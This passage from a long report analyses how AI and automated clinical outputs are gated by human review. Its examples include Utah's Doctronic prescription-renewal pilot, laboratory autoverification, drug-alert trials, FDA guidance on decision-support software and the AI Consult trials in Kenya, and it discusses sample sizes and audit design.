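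Dong and Shinnou's procedure guards against lucky results by requiring more confidence for each cut-off on a list. That works for five cut-offs but not for months of changes to prompts, drug lists and reviewers' instructions. A simpler method is to split the cases. The hospital makes all its choices using development cases, freezes the gate, and then tests it on held-out cases that it did not use to make those choices.

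*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for AI agents that do professional work. On the development cases, READY searches for the cheapest rule that meets a target for the share of cases the AI and its reviewers together get right. On the held-out cases, it calculates a lower confidence bound on that share, and the gate qualifies only if the bound reaches the target. If the gate fails, the designer must test any revised version on new cases.

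The held-out cases also have to be independent. If 1,200 answers concern only 100 patients, one misread record can produce a dozen errors, so the hospital should calculate its bound by patient. Asking the same question ten times doesn't produce ten independent cases. A hospital that tests several products and buys whichever one passes needs a stricter confidence level, because each additional product increases the chance that one will pass by luck.

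### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, then gave a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. One such question was whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The gate accepted confident verdicts and sent the rest to a clinician.

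Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its audits and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A clinic that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would have to review 96 more audits per 1,000.

Those percentages depend on how good the reviewer is. If the gate accepts a share c of cases without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the overall share is

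R = ca + (1 − c)h

READY can use a measured value for h, the reviewers' accuracy, but the audit study assumed one. Suppose a gate accepts 70% of cases and 78% of those are right. If reviewers get 80% of the remaining cases right, overall accuracy is 78.6%, which meets the target, but at 65% it falls to 74.1%, which does not. Reviewers would need to get about 71% right to meet the target, before any margin for chance.

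A perfect reviewer who saw a random 12% of GPT-5.4's audits would raise it to 76%. The shares in the study are much larger, probably because it assumes a fallible reviewer and allows a margin for chance. A real clinician might do worse than the assumed reviewer, since the gate sends the hardest cases and the clinician may see the AI's wrong verdict first. Chatrath and colleagues recommend publishing the lowest value of h at which a gate still qualifies. The hospital could then compare that value with its pharmacists' results on planted errors.

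The comparison is good evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs, but weak evidence that any clinic would need exactly 29.6%. Most of the authors work for Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation services and so benefits if customers stop relying on benchmark scores. The 76% target is also low, because it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. READY's basic measure counts a fatal error the same as a trivial one unless the user adds a separate limit on severe harm.

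### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah planned from the start to loosen the gate in its Doctronic pilot in stages. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks a national dispensing record for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or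 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The list of eligible drugs keeps out many dangerous requests. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it contains about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems incomplete, because the memorandum also proposes requiring current laboratory results for three anti-clotting drugs on the list.

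The system must refer a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. But if the system can't read the label or match the patient's name, it refuses the request and gives an email address for technical support. For someone about to run out of tablets, advice to ask a pharmacist would be more useful, since Utah pharmacists can dispense emergency refills of many drugs.

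When the system does recommend a renewal, the check depends on the phase:

| Phase | Physician's check | Length in the signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | Approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| Two | Reviews every renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | Reviews a monthly sample of 5–10% | Rest of the pilot |

Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every renewal.

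Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts the first 250 patients overall, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* counts 250 renewals in each drug class. They differ because the state changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. At first the whole pilot could advance after a total of 250. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves.

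### Did physicians agree 91% or 97% of the time?

Both figures come from the results that the state published in May 2026. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other cases, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

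The second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it, because nobody sought one when the first physician agreed with the AI. The relevant figure for a gate that relies on one physician's approval is 91%.

For every 100 requests, the system recommended 72 renewals and referred the other 28 to a physician. The first physician questioned six or seven of the renewals, and about two satisfied neither physician. Physicians judged about nine of the referrals too cautious.

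Which figure is used could decide whether a pilot advances. For newer pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats a condition, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would fail that test at 91% and pass it at 97%. The agreement governing Doctronic's own pilot lists the rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no passing score.

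The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Testing this claim properly requires two physicians to judge the same unselected cases, but the May results describe second reviews only of disputed cases.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't rule out mistakes, because the physicians judged each renewal from the information that the AI had gathered. The dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but it doesn't reliably show new kidney disease, a pregnancy, or another doctor's decision to stop the drug. If the AI doesn't ask about these and the patient doesn't mention them, the AI and the physician can make the same mistake.

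The state considered requiring access to full medical records. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth visit, and document why anyone declines. It reasoned that about 22% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider and that many ordinary renewals also happen without full records. According to the memorandum, this comparison has a weakness, because an emergency doctor can at least examine the patient and missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

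### The board's request for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that nobody had consulted the board before the pilot began, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. They kept the power to change or cancel the program.

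That reply is a better answer to the case for an immediate halt than to the board's main objection. Physician approval protects patients in phase one, but phase one is meant to help decide whether to stop requiring that approval. The state does have a reason to continue, because delays in getting medicines also harm people. Its memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year linked to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. But many of those patients stop for reasons that easier renewals wouldn't change, and about three months into the pilot the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefit.

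The office knew of no serious safety incident by then either. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. But outside testers did find weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit.

In response to the objections, the state formed a working group with the board and started an independent evaluation, which Stanford Law School had noted in March was missing. It also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. For the clot-preventing drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed asking about bleeding before every refill, referring any "yes" to a physician, and adding a physician visit at about 90 days.

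Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic among the state's pilots, shortly before Doctronic's 12-month term was due to end. According to the office's FAQ, continuing beyond October would require a new decision, but the FAQ doesn't record one. At the end of 2026, it is therefore unclear whether the state extended the pilot or whether any group of drugs has left phase one.

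Utah has meanwhile let AI make a riskier kind of decision. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reported that the state had authorized Nolla Health's system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Nolla's gate is stricter because two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, and the system can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin.

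### What 250 reviewed cases can show

A sample of 250 is large enough to reveal common faults. If one renewal in 50 had a serious problem that physicians could recognize, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If the rate were one in 1,000, the sample would have a 78% chance of including none. Even if all 250 cases were flawless, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, by the 3/n rule.

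Phase two would add 1,000 patients. If physicians found no harmful renewals in 1,250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no harmful renewals.

Counting each medication group separately is a clear improvement because a long run of safe allergy tablet renewals can no longer loosen the gate for heart drugs. But a rare drug can still go nearly untested within its group. If flecainide had stayed on the list and made up 1% of cardiovascular renewals, 250 cases would have included only two or three flecainide renewals.

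The 95% agreement rule for newer pilots needs a margin for chance too. If physicians disagree with 12 of 250 prescriptions, observed agreement is 95.2%, but true agreement could easily be below 95%. Under READY's approach, a 250-case pilot could show that true agreement is at least 95% only if physicians disagreed with six or fewer prescriptions.

Some harms also appear only after the review ends. A physician can spot a dangerous combination of drugs on the day of the renewal, but bone loss from long-term prednisone develops slowly. Phase one measures whether physicians object to a renewal, which is only an indirect sign of whether it harms the patient.

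Two hundred and fifty cases can therefore justify moving a low-risk group to phase two, where a physician still sees each renewal soon after release and can correct most mistakes. That is too few for drugs such as those that prevent clots, where a few days of error could be fatal. Utah should keep physician approval for these drugs until it has thousands of reviewed cases, or keep it permanently.

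### Auditing what the gate releases

Reviewers who check only the answers a gate holds can't tell which errors it missed. The hospital's pharmacists see the 90 wrong answers the gate holds each week, but not the ten wrong answers among the 9,415 it releases. If the assistant began wording doses in a way the trigger missed, fewer answers would reach the pharmacists and the gate would appear to be improving.

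The hospital should therefore audit a random sample of released answers, including those that never met the trigger. Checking 200 a week at three minutes each would take ten hours a week. Over 13 weeks, the audit would cover 2,600 answers and find about three errors at the normal error rate, or about 13 if the rate rose to 0.5%.

An alarm set at seven errors would go off by chance in about 2% of normal quarters and would catch the higher rate 97% of the time, provided that the auditors recognize the errors they see. But at the higher rate the hospital would release about 47 wrong answers a week, or more than 600 in the quarter, so it should keep a running count of the errors auditors find and act as soon as the count reaches seven.

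The hospital can find errors sooner by sampling more heavily where they are most likely, such as just below the cut-off. It then has to adjust each error's weight for the sampling rate, as Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm does, or the heavier sampling would make the gate look worse than it is.

Utah's phase three relies on the same kind of audit. Suppose the system issued 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was harmful. A 5% sample would include a harmful renewal about once every ten months, by which time about 20 patients would have received one. A 10% sample would include one about every five months, by which time about ten patients would have. Audits of this size can track the overall quality of renewals, but the state also needs reports from patients, pharmacists and hospitals to detect rare harm.

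### Retesting after a change

In a commentary described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that vendors may significantly change an AI system after an organization adopts it, without the scrutiny the system first received.

Utah's agreement describes "continuous system optimization", in which clinical outcomes feed back into the AI's training. After physicians judged some referrals overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Fewer needless referrals would help patients, but tuning also changes the rule being tested. If Doctronic tuned the system after 150 renewals in a group, only the remaining 100 would provide evidence about the version to be released in phase two, so the count should restart at zero after tuning.

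How much the hospital has to retest depends on what changed. If it moves only the cut-off, the answers stay the same, so it can apply the new cut-off to saved answers. If the model, its instructions or its access to records changes, the hospital has to generate new answers. It could run the old and new versions on 5,000 saved questions and have pharmacists examine only the answers that differ in substance. If 4% differed, examining those 200 would take ten hours. Because the hospital has already used those questions, a new version that looks better still has to pass a test on fresh held-out cases before it replaces the old one.

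Changes to the staff and their working conditions count too. A gate that qualified with six-minute reviews hasn't qualified with three-minute ones.

### When to tighten and when to loosen

Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but an official who hesitates to cancel a whole program may do nothing about a moderate problem. The rules for Utah's newer pilots are better because they specify an intermediate step. After a severe adverse event or a critical system failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and the system returns to full physician review. A pilot that misses a benchmark also cannot advance.

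The hospital could write similar rules before its gate goes live:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A released answer causes serious harm, or nearly does | A pharmacist checks every answer about that drug group from the same day |
| The running audit count reaches seven errors within 13 weeks | A pharmacist checks every answer that meets the trigger until the hospital finds the cause |
| The model or its instructions change | The old version stays in use until the new one passes a held-out test |
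| Pharmacists miss more than one in ten planted errors | The hospital withholds doubtful answers until it has improved the review |
| A looser rule passes a held-out test, and a full quarter of audits stays below the alarm | The hospital loosens the gate for one drug group |

These rules require much less evidence to tighten the gate than to loosen it. That suits the hospital, where releasing a wrong dose does 50 times as much harm as withholding a sound answer. Loosening also reduces the evidence available later. In Utah's phase one a physician reviews every renewal, but in phase three at least 90% go unreviewed, so a mistaken decision to loosen the gate is harder to discover.

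Tightening the gate also needs limits. The hospital's gate releases about ten wrong answers in a normal week, so a rule that restored full review after any error would make full review permanent. Full review of the 2,000 answers that meet the trigger takes 100 hours a week, and tired pharmacists would miss more errors. The hospital should therefore limit any added review to the affected drugs where possible, and state what would end it. After a harmful answer about potassium, for example, the hospital could check every potassium answer until it has found and fixed the cause and passed a new held-out test on potassium questions.

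## How clinical laboratories, drug alerts and AI advice are gated

In many hospital laboratories, software releases routine test results and holds the rest for a specialist. Laboratories call this autoverification and have had a guideline for it since 2006. It is the existing system most like the invented hospital's gate, because the software can keep a result from reaching the ward. Most drug alerts only warn the prescribing doctor. In AI Consult, a tool used by clinics in Kenya, an AI model checks the clinician's decisions rather than the reverse.

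### One potassium result

Too much or too little potassium in the blood can stop the heart, and a badly taken sample can make a normal level look dangerous. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes how software at a 535-bed university hospital in Türkiye checks the results of potassium and dozens of other tests against a set of rules. The software applies all the rules at once and releases only results that break none of them.

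Suppose a patient's potassium is 4.9 millimoles per liter (mmol/L) today and was 4.1 five days ago. (The patient and the normal range are illustrative, but the rules are the hospital's.)

| Rule | What the software looks at | This result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | The analyzer's readings of samples with known values | Passes |
| Instrument flags | Warnings of clots, carry-over from another sample or mechanical faults | Passes |
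| Hemolysis index | Signs of burst red blood cells, which leak potassium into the sample | Passes |
| Measuring range | Whether the analyzer can measure this level accurately | Passes |
| Normal range | 3.5 to 5.1 mmol/L | Passes |
| Critical value | Levels that need urgent treatment | Passes |
| Consistency | The patient's other results, such as calcium | Passes |
| Previous result | A change of more than 14.4% from a result in the past 90 days | Fails: up 19.5% |

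The software holds the result and shows the specialist which rule it broke. A specialist who saw only the value 4.9 would probably have approved it.

The 14.4% limit comes from a formula for how much two results from a stable patient should differ:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(A² + W²)

Here A is the analyzer's variation and W is the normal variation within one person, both in percent. The formula includes √2 because both results vary. With the factor 1.96, about 95% of stable patients stay within the limit, so the rule wrongly holds about one stable patient's result in 20.

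Laboratories use this comparison mainly to catch samples that came from the wrong patient or were diluted by drip fluid. It works poorly for potassium, according to Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025). Potassium typically varies by 3.9% within one person and only 5.3% between people, so if someone swaps two patients' samples, both results will often look plausible. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, varies by 4.4% within one person and 16.2% between people, which makes a swap much easier to spot. A rule that works for one kind of claim can therefore miss nearly all errors in another, even on the same blood sample.

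Suppose a potassium reading is 7.4 mmol/L. If the patient's calcium is also below 8 mg/dL, the sample may contain EDTA, an additive in some collection tubes that adds potassium and binds calcium. The Turkish hospital's software holds any potassium result above 7 mmol/L that comes with low calcium, low magnesium or a low level of a certain enzyme. Without that rule, a doctor might treat a healthy patient for dangerously high potassium, and the treatment could push the potassium too low.

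### Results that can't wait

A reading of 7.4 may also be real, in which case the patient could die while the laboratory investigates. Rimac and colleagues recommend that software never release a critical result on its own. A specialist should validate it, and the laboratory should report it to the clinician immediately.

Laboratories differ on whether to verify a critical result before or after telling the clinician. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, which covers blood-clotting tests, a specialist checks the result and repeats the test before the result goes on a list for an immediate phone call. The Turkish laboratory tells the clinician first and verifies the result afterwards. Calling first causes some false alarms but gives the clinician time to examine the patient, run a heart trace and take another sample. The better order depends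 on how long the repeat takes. For potassium, where minutes can matter, the Turkish order seems safer as long as the caller says the result is unconfirmed.

Many hospitals also require whoever answers the phone to write the result down and read it back, so the caller can correct mistakes such as hearing 7.4 as 4.7.

### How many results go out unchecked?

Çinpolat's system released 71.1% of test results without human review. Çinpolat cites rates elsewhere of 75% or more, and in rare cases 95%. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* tried four versions of its rules on 47,887 samples tested for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The four versions released between 79% and 84% of results without review.

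Release rates varied widely between tests. The Turkish system released 97.7% of LDL cholesterol results but only 47.9% of glucose results, largely because the laboratory often didn't know whether the patient had fasted. It released 23.5% of results for a heart failure marker, a test doctors order mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. A gate that compares patients with healthy people will hold most results from a mostly sick group, however accurate those results are.

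Only 21% of tubes passed without any manual check, because a single held result sends a tube to a specialist. If each result had an independent 71.1% chance of passing, a tube with five results would pass 18% of the time. Similarly, a normal range usually covers 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person who has 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result.

The system saved a median of 12 minutes on routine tests and 6 on emergency tests. The share of results that missed the laboratory's time target fell only from 6.4% to 5.8%.

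None of these figures measures how many wrong results the software released. Çinpolat acknowledges that nobody compared the software's decisions with a specialist's on all the same samples, so the rates of false passes and false holds are unknown. That is a serious gap for a gate that decides hundreds of thousands of results a month. Specialists are also an imperfect standard. Çinpolat cites an earlier study in which seven reviewers' agreement with a set of autoverification rules ranged from minimal to moderate.

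The laboratory tested its rules for about six months before relying on them fully. During this trial, the software showed whether it would approve each result, while specialists continued to approve results themselves. The trial revealed a problem with the limits for potassium and similar tests, which were set slightly wider than the normal range. Small changes in voltage or the water supply were shifting some results, but not enough to fail the comparison with the patient's last result, and the software kept approving them. The laboratory then narrowed the limits to the normal range.

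A laboratory can also accumulate many such rules. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a hospital in China where a report had to satisfy all 359 rules for 60 tests. Only eight of those rules covered critical values, while 227 covered the instruments' alarms and measuring ranges.

### Drug alerts and alert fatigue

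Hospital software also checks prescriptions as doctors enter them and alerts them to problems, such as two drugs that are dangerous together. Most of these alerts are soft, meaning the doctor can dismiss them and continue with the prescription.

Doctors dismiss most drug alerts. One health-care organization switched off its interaction alerts of intermediate severity, hoping that clinicians would pay more attention to the rest. Acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4% of the orders that triggered alerts. Among orders that triggered just one alert, the number with interaction alerts fell by 69%, and acceptance rose by only 1.8 points. Cutting the number of alerts reduces wasted time, but this evidence suggests it doesn't restore much trust.

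Clinicians call this problem alert fatigue. Brian Strom, who led a trial of drug alerts at the University of Pennsylvania, said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that there are millions of possible drug interactions and that researchers have proven very few to be clinically important. An alert system that covers all of them will mostly interrupt doctors unnecessarily, just as most of the answers the hospital holds are sound, because real problems are rare in both cases.

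A doctor may be right to override an alert. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may already have ordered extra blood tests. The override rate therefore doesn't measure how many alerts doctors are wrong to dismiss. Experts have to review each case to find that out, as they did in a later trial of AI Consult.

The research on whether alerts help is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* assessed 13 randomized trials and 56 before-and-after studies. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes.

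### The warfarin trial

Strom's trial tested a much stronger alert on one of the few drug interactions known to matter. Patients taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a pharmacist already phoned any doctor who ordered both, but some doctors still prescribed them together.

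The new alert described in Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011) blocked the order and showed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A doctor could override it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the order could still go through, but the steps were deliberately inconvenient.

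In a trial that began in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to the new alert or the usual phone call. (Published accounts give the total as either 1,971 or 1,981.) They counted a success whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of when the alert appeared or would have appeared.

| | New alert | Usual phone call |
|---|---|---|
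| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with delayed or missed treatment | 4 | Not reported |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the new alert. Its effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

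The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007, after about six months, because of the four patients in the last row. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got it preventively. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. None of the four had an infection or clot that the researchers could trace to the delay, but the board judged the risk too serious to continue. The board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the alert would work that it hesitated to let half the clinicians go without it.

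The trial's main measure was whether doctors refrained from reordering the drug within ten minutes, so most of those patients would have counted as successes even though they urgently needed the antibiotic. The measure tracked whether the gate changed doctors' behavior, and the researchers found the harm only because they looked for it separately every month.

The alert stopped about 85 more orders than the phone call did, or roughly 21 for every delayed or missed treatment. Stopping 21 risky orders might well prevent more harm than one delay causes. But the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so many of those orders were repeats for the same person, and the alert disrupted treatment for about one patient in 13. Strom and Schinnar conclude that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had counted how many patients bled. The board's decision was reasonable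 with so little evidence of benefit, but it doesn't prove that the alert did more harm than good.

Drawing on the trial, Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should reserve hard stops for situations with no acceptable exception, such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Warfarin with the antibiotic doesn't qualify, because some patients need both. After the trial, the Penn hospitals relied on a call from a pharmacist instead, and about 300 patients a year still received the combination.

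### When US law relies on the clinician

A doctor can override an alert sensibly only if the reason for it is clear. US law makes a similar distinction when it decides which software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it reads them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January:

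1. The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and genetic sequences.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a single test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct that judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

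Ordinary drug-interaction alerts can meet all four criteria. Software that does so falls outside the FDA's rules for devices, so the clinician may be the only person who checks it. For the fourth criterion, which covers what that clinician needs, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the information the software uses, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show what is missing from the patient's record.

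A large study can't replace information about what a suggestion is based on. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram has learned from 100,000 cases at ten sites. It still counts as a device because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or show which facts about the patient led to the suggestion.

The FDA is more likely to regulate software as a device when the decision is urgent, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. Its guidance also warns that people rely too much on automated suggestions, following wrong advice or failing to act when no alert appears, and that time pressure makes this worse. Software that predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt from device rules, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is always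 a device. In effect, the FDA requires approval of the whole product when it doesn't expect anyone to check each output in time.

The approach is sensible, but in the trials where AI gave wrong advice, clinicians often missed errors they could have caught. The fourth criterion is better treated as a minimum condition for a human check than as evidence that one takes place.

Lawyers have criticized the guidance as incomplete. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA still hasn't said when a decision is "time-critical". In the FDA's examples, a 24-hour prediction of heart trouble is too urgent and a 90-day estimate of the risk of dying after a lung transplant is not, but a developer whose software predicts the coming week has to guess. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA now considers urgency under both the third and fourth criteria.

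Covington also objects that the guidance offers no new policy for tools that patients use themselves, such as symptom checkers and health chatbots. Drafts before 2022 had proposed leaving some of them alone. The FDA holds that software advising patients is a device, because the third criterion covers only professionals, and that its older policies still apply. Treating patients' tools more strictly makes sense because patients are least able to review the basis of a recommendation. But the lack of a new policy leaves makers of general chatbots unsure which of their chatbots' answers, if any, the agency will act on.

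Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, criticize the FDA for issuing the guidance without public comment. They add that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The guidance does list AI among the methods a developer might need to describe, but it has no rules for language models. Its criteria have the same weakness as other triggers based on type of use, because one general-purpose assistant can give both exempt and regulated advice.

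The FDA has started to address generative AI separately, publishing a discussion paper in August 2026 on medical devices that use it (FDA, 2026). The paper is an early step and is not binding. It sorts risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports this structure. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November.

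### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it reads the patient's record each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and returns one of three signals:

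| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing; a check mark appears |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | Nothing; a bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A possible safety problem | Read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing |

Even after a red signal, the clinician can acknowledge the pop-up and change nothing. This makes the signal far weaker than the alert in Strom's trial and much less likely to delay treatment.

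Penda had to solve problems that any gate could have. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier. It added the green check mark after clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was still coming. When the system slowed down under heavy use, Penda rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average. It chose GPT-4o partly for speed, because even good advice was useless if it arrived too late.

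Penda set the thresholds by giving the model written definitions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, triggered a red signal. Early versions also gave a red signal when the clinician's notes left out parts of the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked too drastically, so Penda relaxed the rule.

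Penda then gave about half its clinicians access to AI Consult. For the rest, the tool ran silently so that researchers could see which signals those clinicians would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had used AI, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
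|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that without AI Consult, the physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. With so many errors to find, even a mediocre checker would raise more true alarms than false ones. That would be much harder when checking the hospital's assistant, which is wrong 1% or 2% of the time.

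Clinicians needed a lot of encouragement to act on the tool's alerts. In the first month, those who could see the red signals resolved only slightly more of the problems than those who couldn't. Penda found that the alerts were generally good, so it coached clinicians individually and showed them how often they left a problem unresolved compared with their colleagues. The tool's effect on errors then grew. Clinicians also learned to avoid setting off red signals, and the share of visits that initially triggered one fell from 45% to 35%.

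Patients didn't clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients had follow-up data. Penda's safety reports included no case where the advice actively caused harm.

Part of the reduction in errors may also reflect better notes rather than better care, because the physicians judged written records and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who did the rating. Hiding which visits used AI protects against much of the bias this could cause, but OpenAI's involvement is still a reason to want a trial run by others. Treatment errors fell by 22% when rated by GPT-4.1, compared with 13% when rated by the physicians,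 which is another sign that ratings from a model in the same family are too favorable.

### A trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports such a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, then followed 9,691 patients to see whether treatment failed within 14 days. Three of the authors work for Penda and none for OpenAI.

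Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large harm or a very large benefit, but is consistent with either a modest benefit or none. Treatment fails for few primary care patients, whatever the clinician does. The researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions.

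Experts again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, but clinicians in both groups were about equally likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly and to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Better records apparently didn't lead to better decisions on these common conditions, or the numbers were too small to detect an improvement.

The trial also counted overrides in detail, which usually isn't done for drug alerts. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of the 1,000 decisions justified. Even if all 284 were among the 805 cases in which clinicians set aside some or all of the advice, only about 35% of those overrides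 would have been justified.

This is stronger evidence of wrongly ignored warnings than any override rate. It also suggests why the tool had little effect on patients, although the panel could read only the record and may have missed clinicians' reasons for disagreeing. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives for using the tool, so its result better reflects what happens when a clinic installs such a system than what the system could achieve with months of coaching. The tool could also help a few patients without changing the average outcome. One Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and that a specialist confirmed the child had a serious condition.

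### From test results to free text

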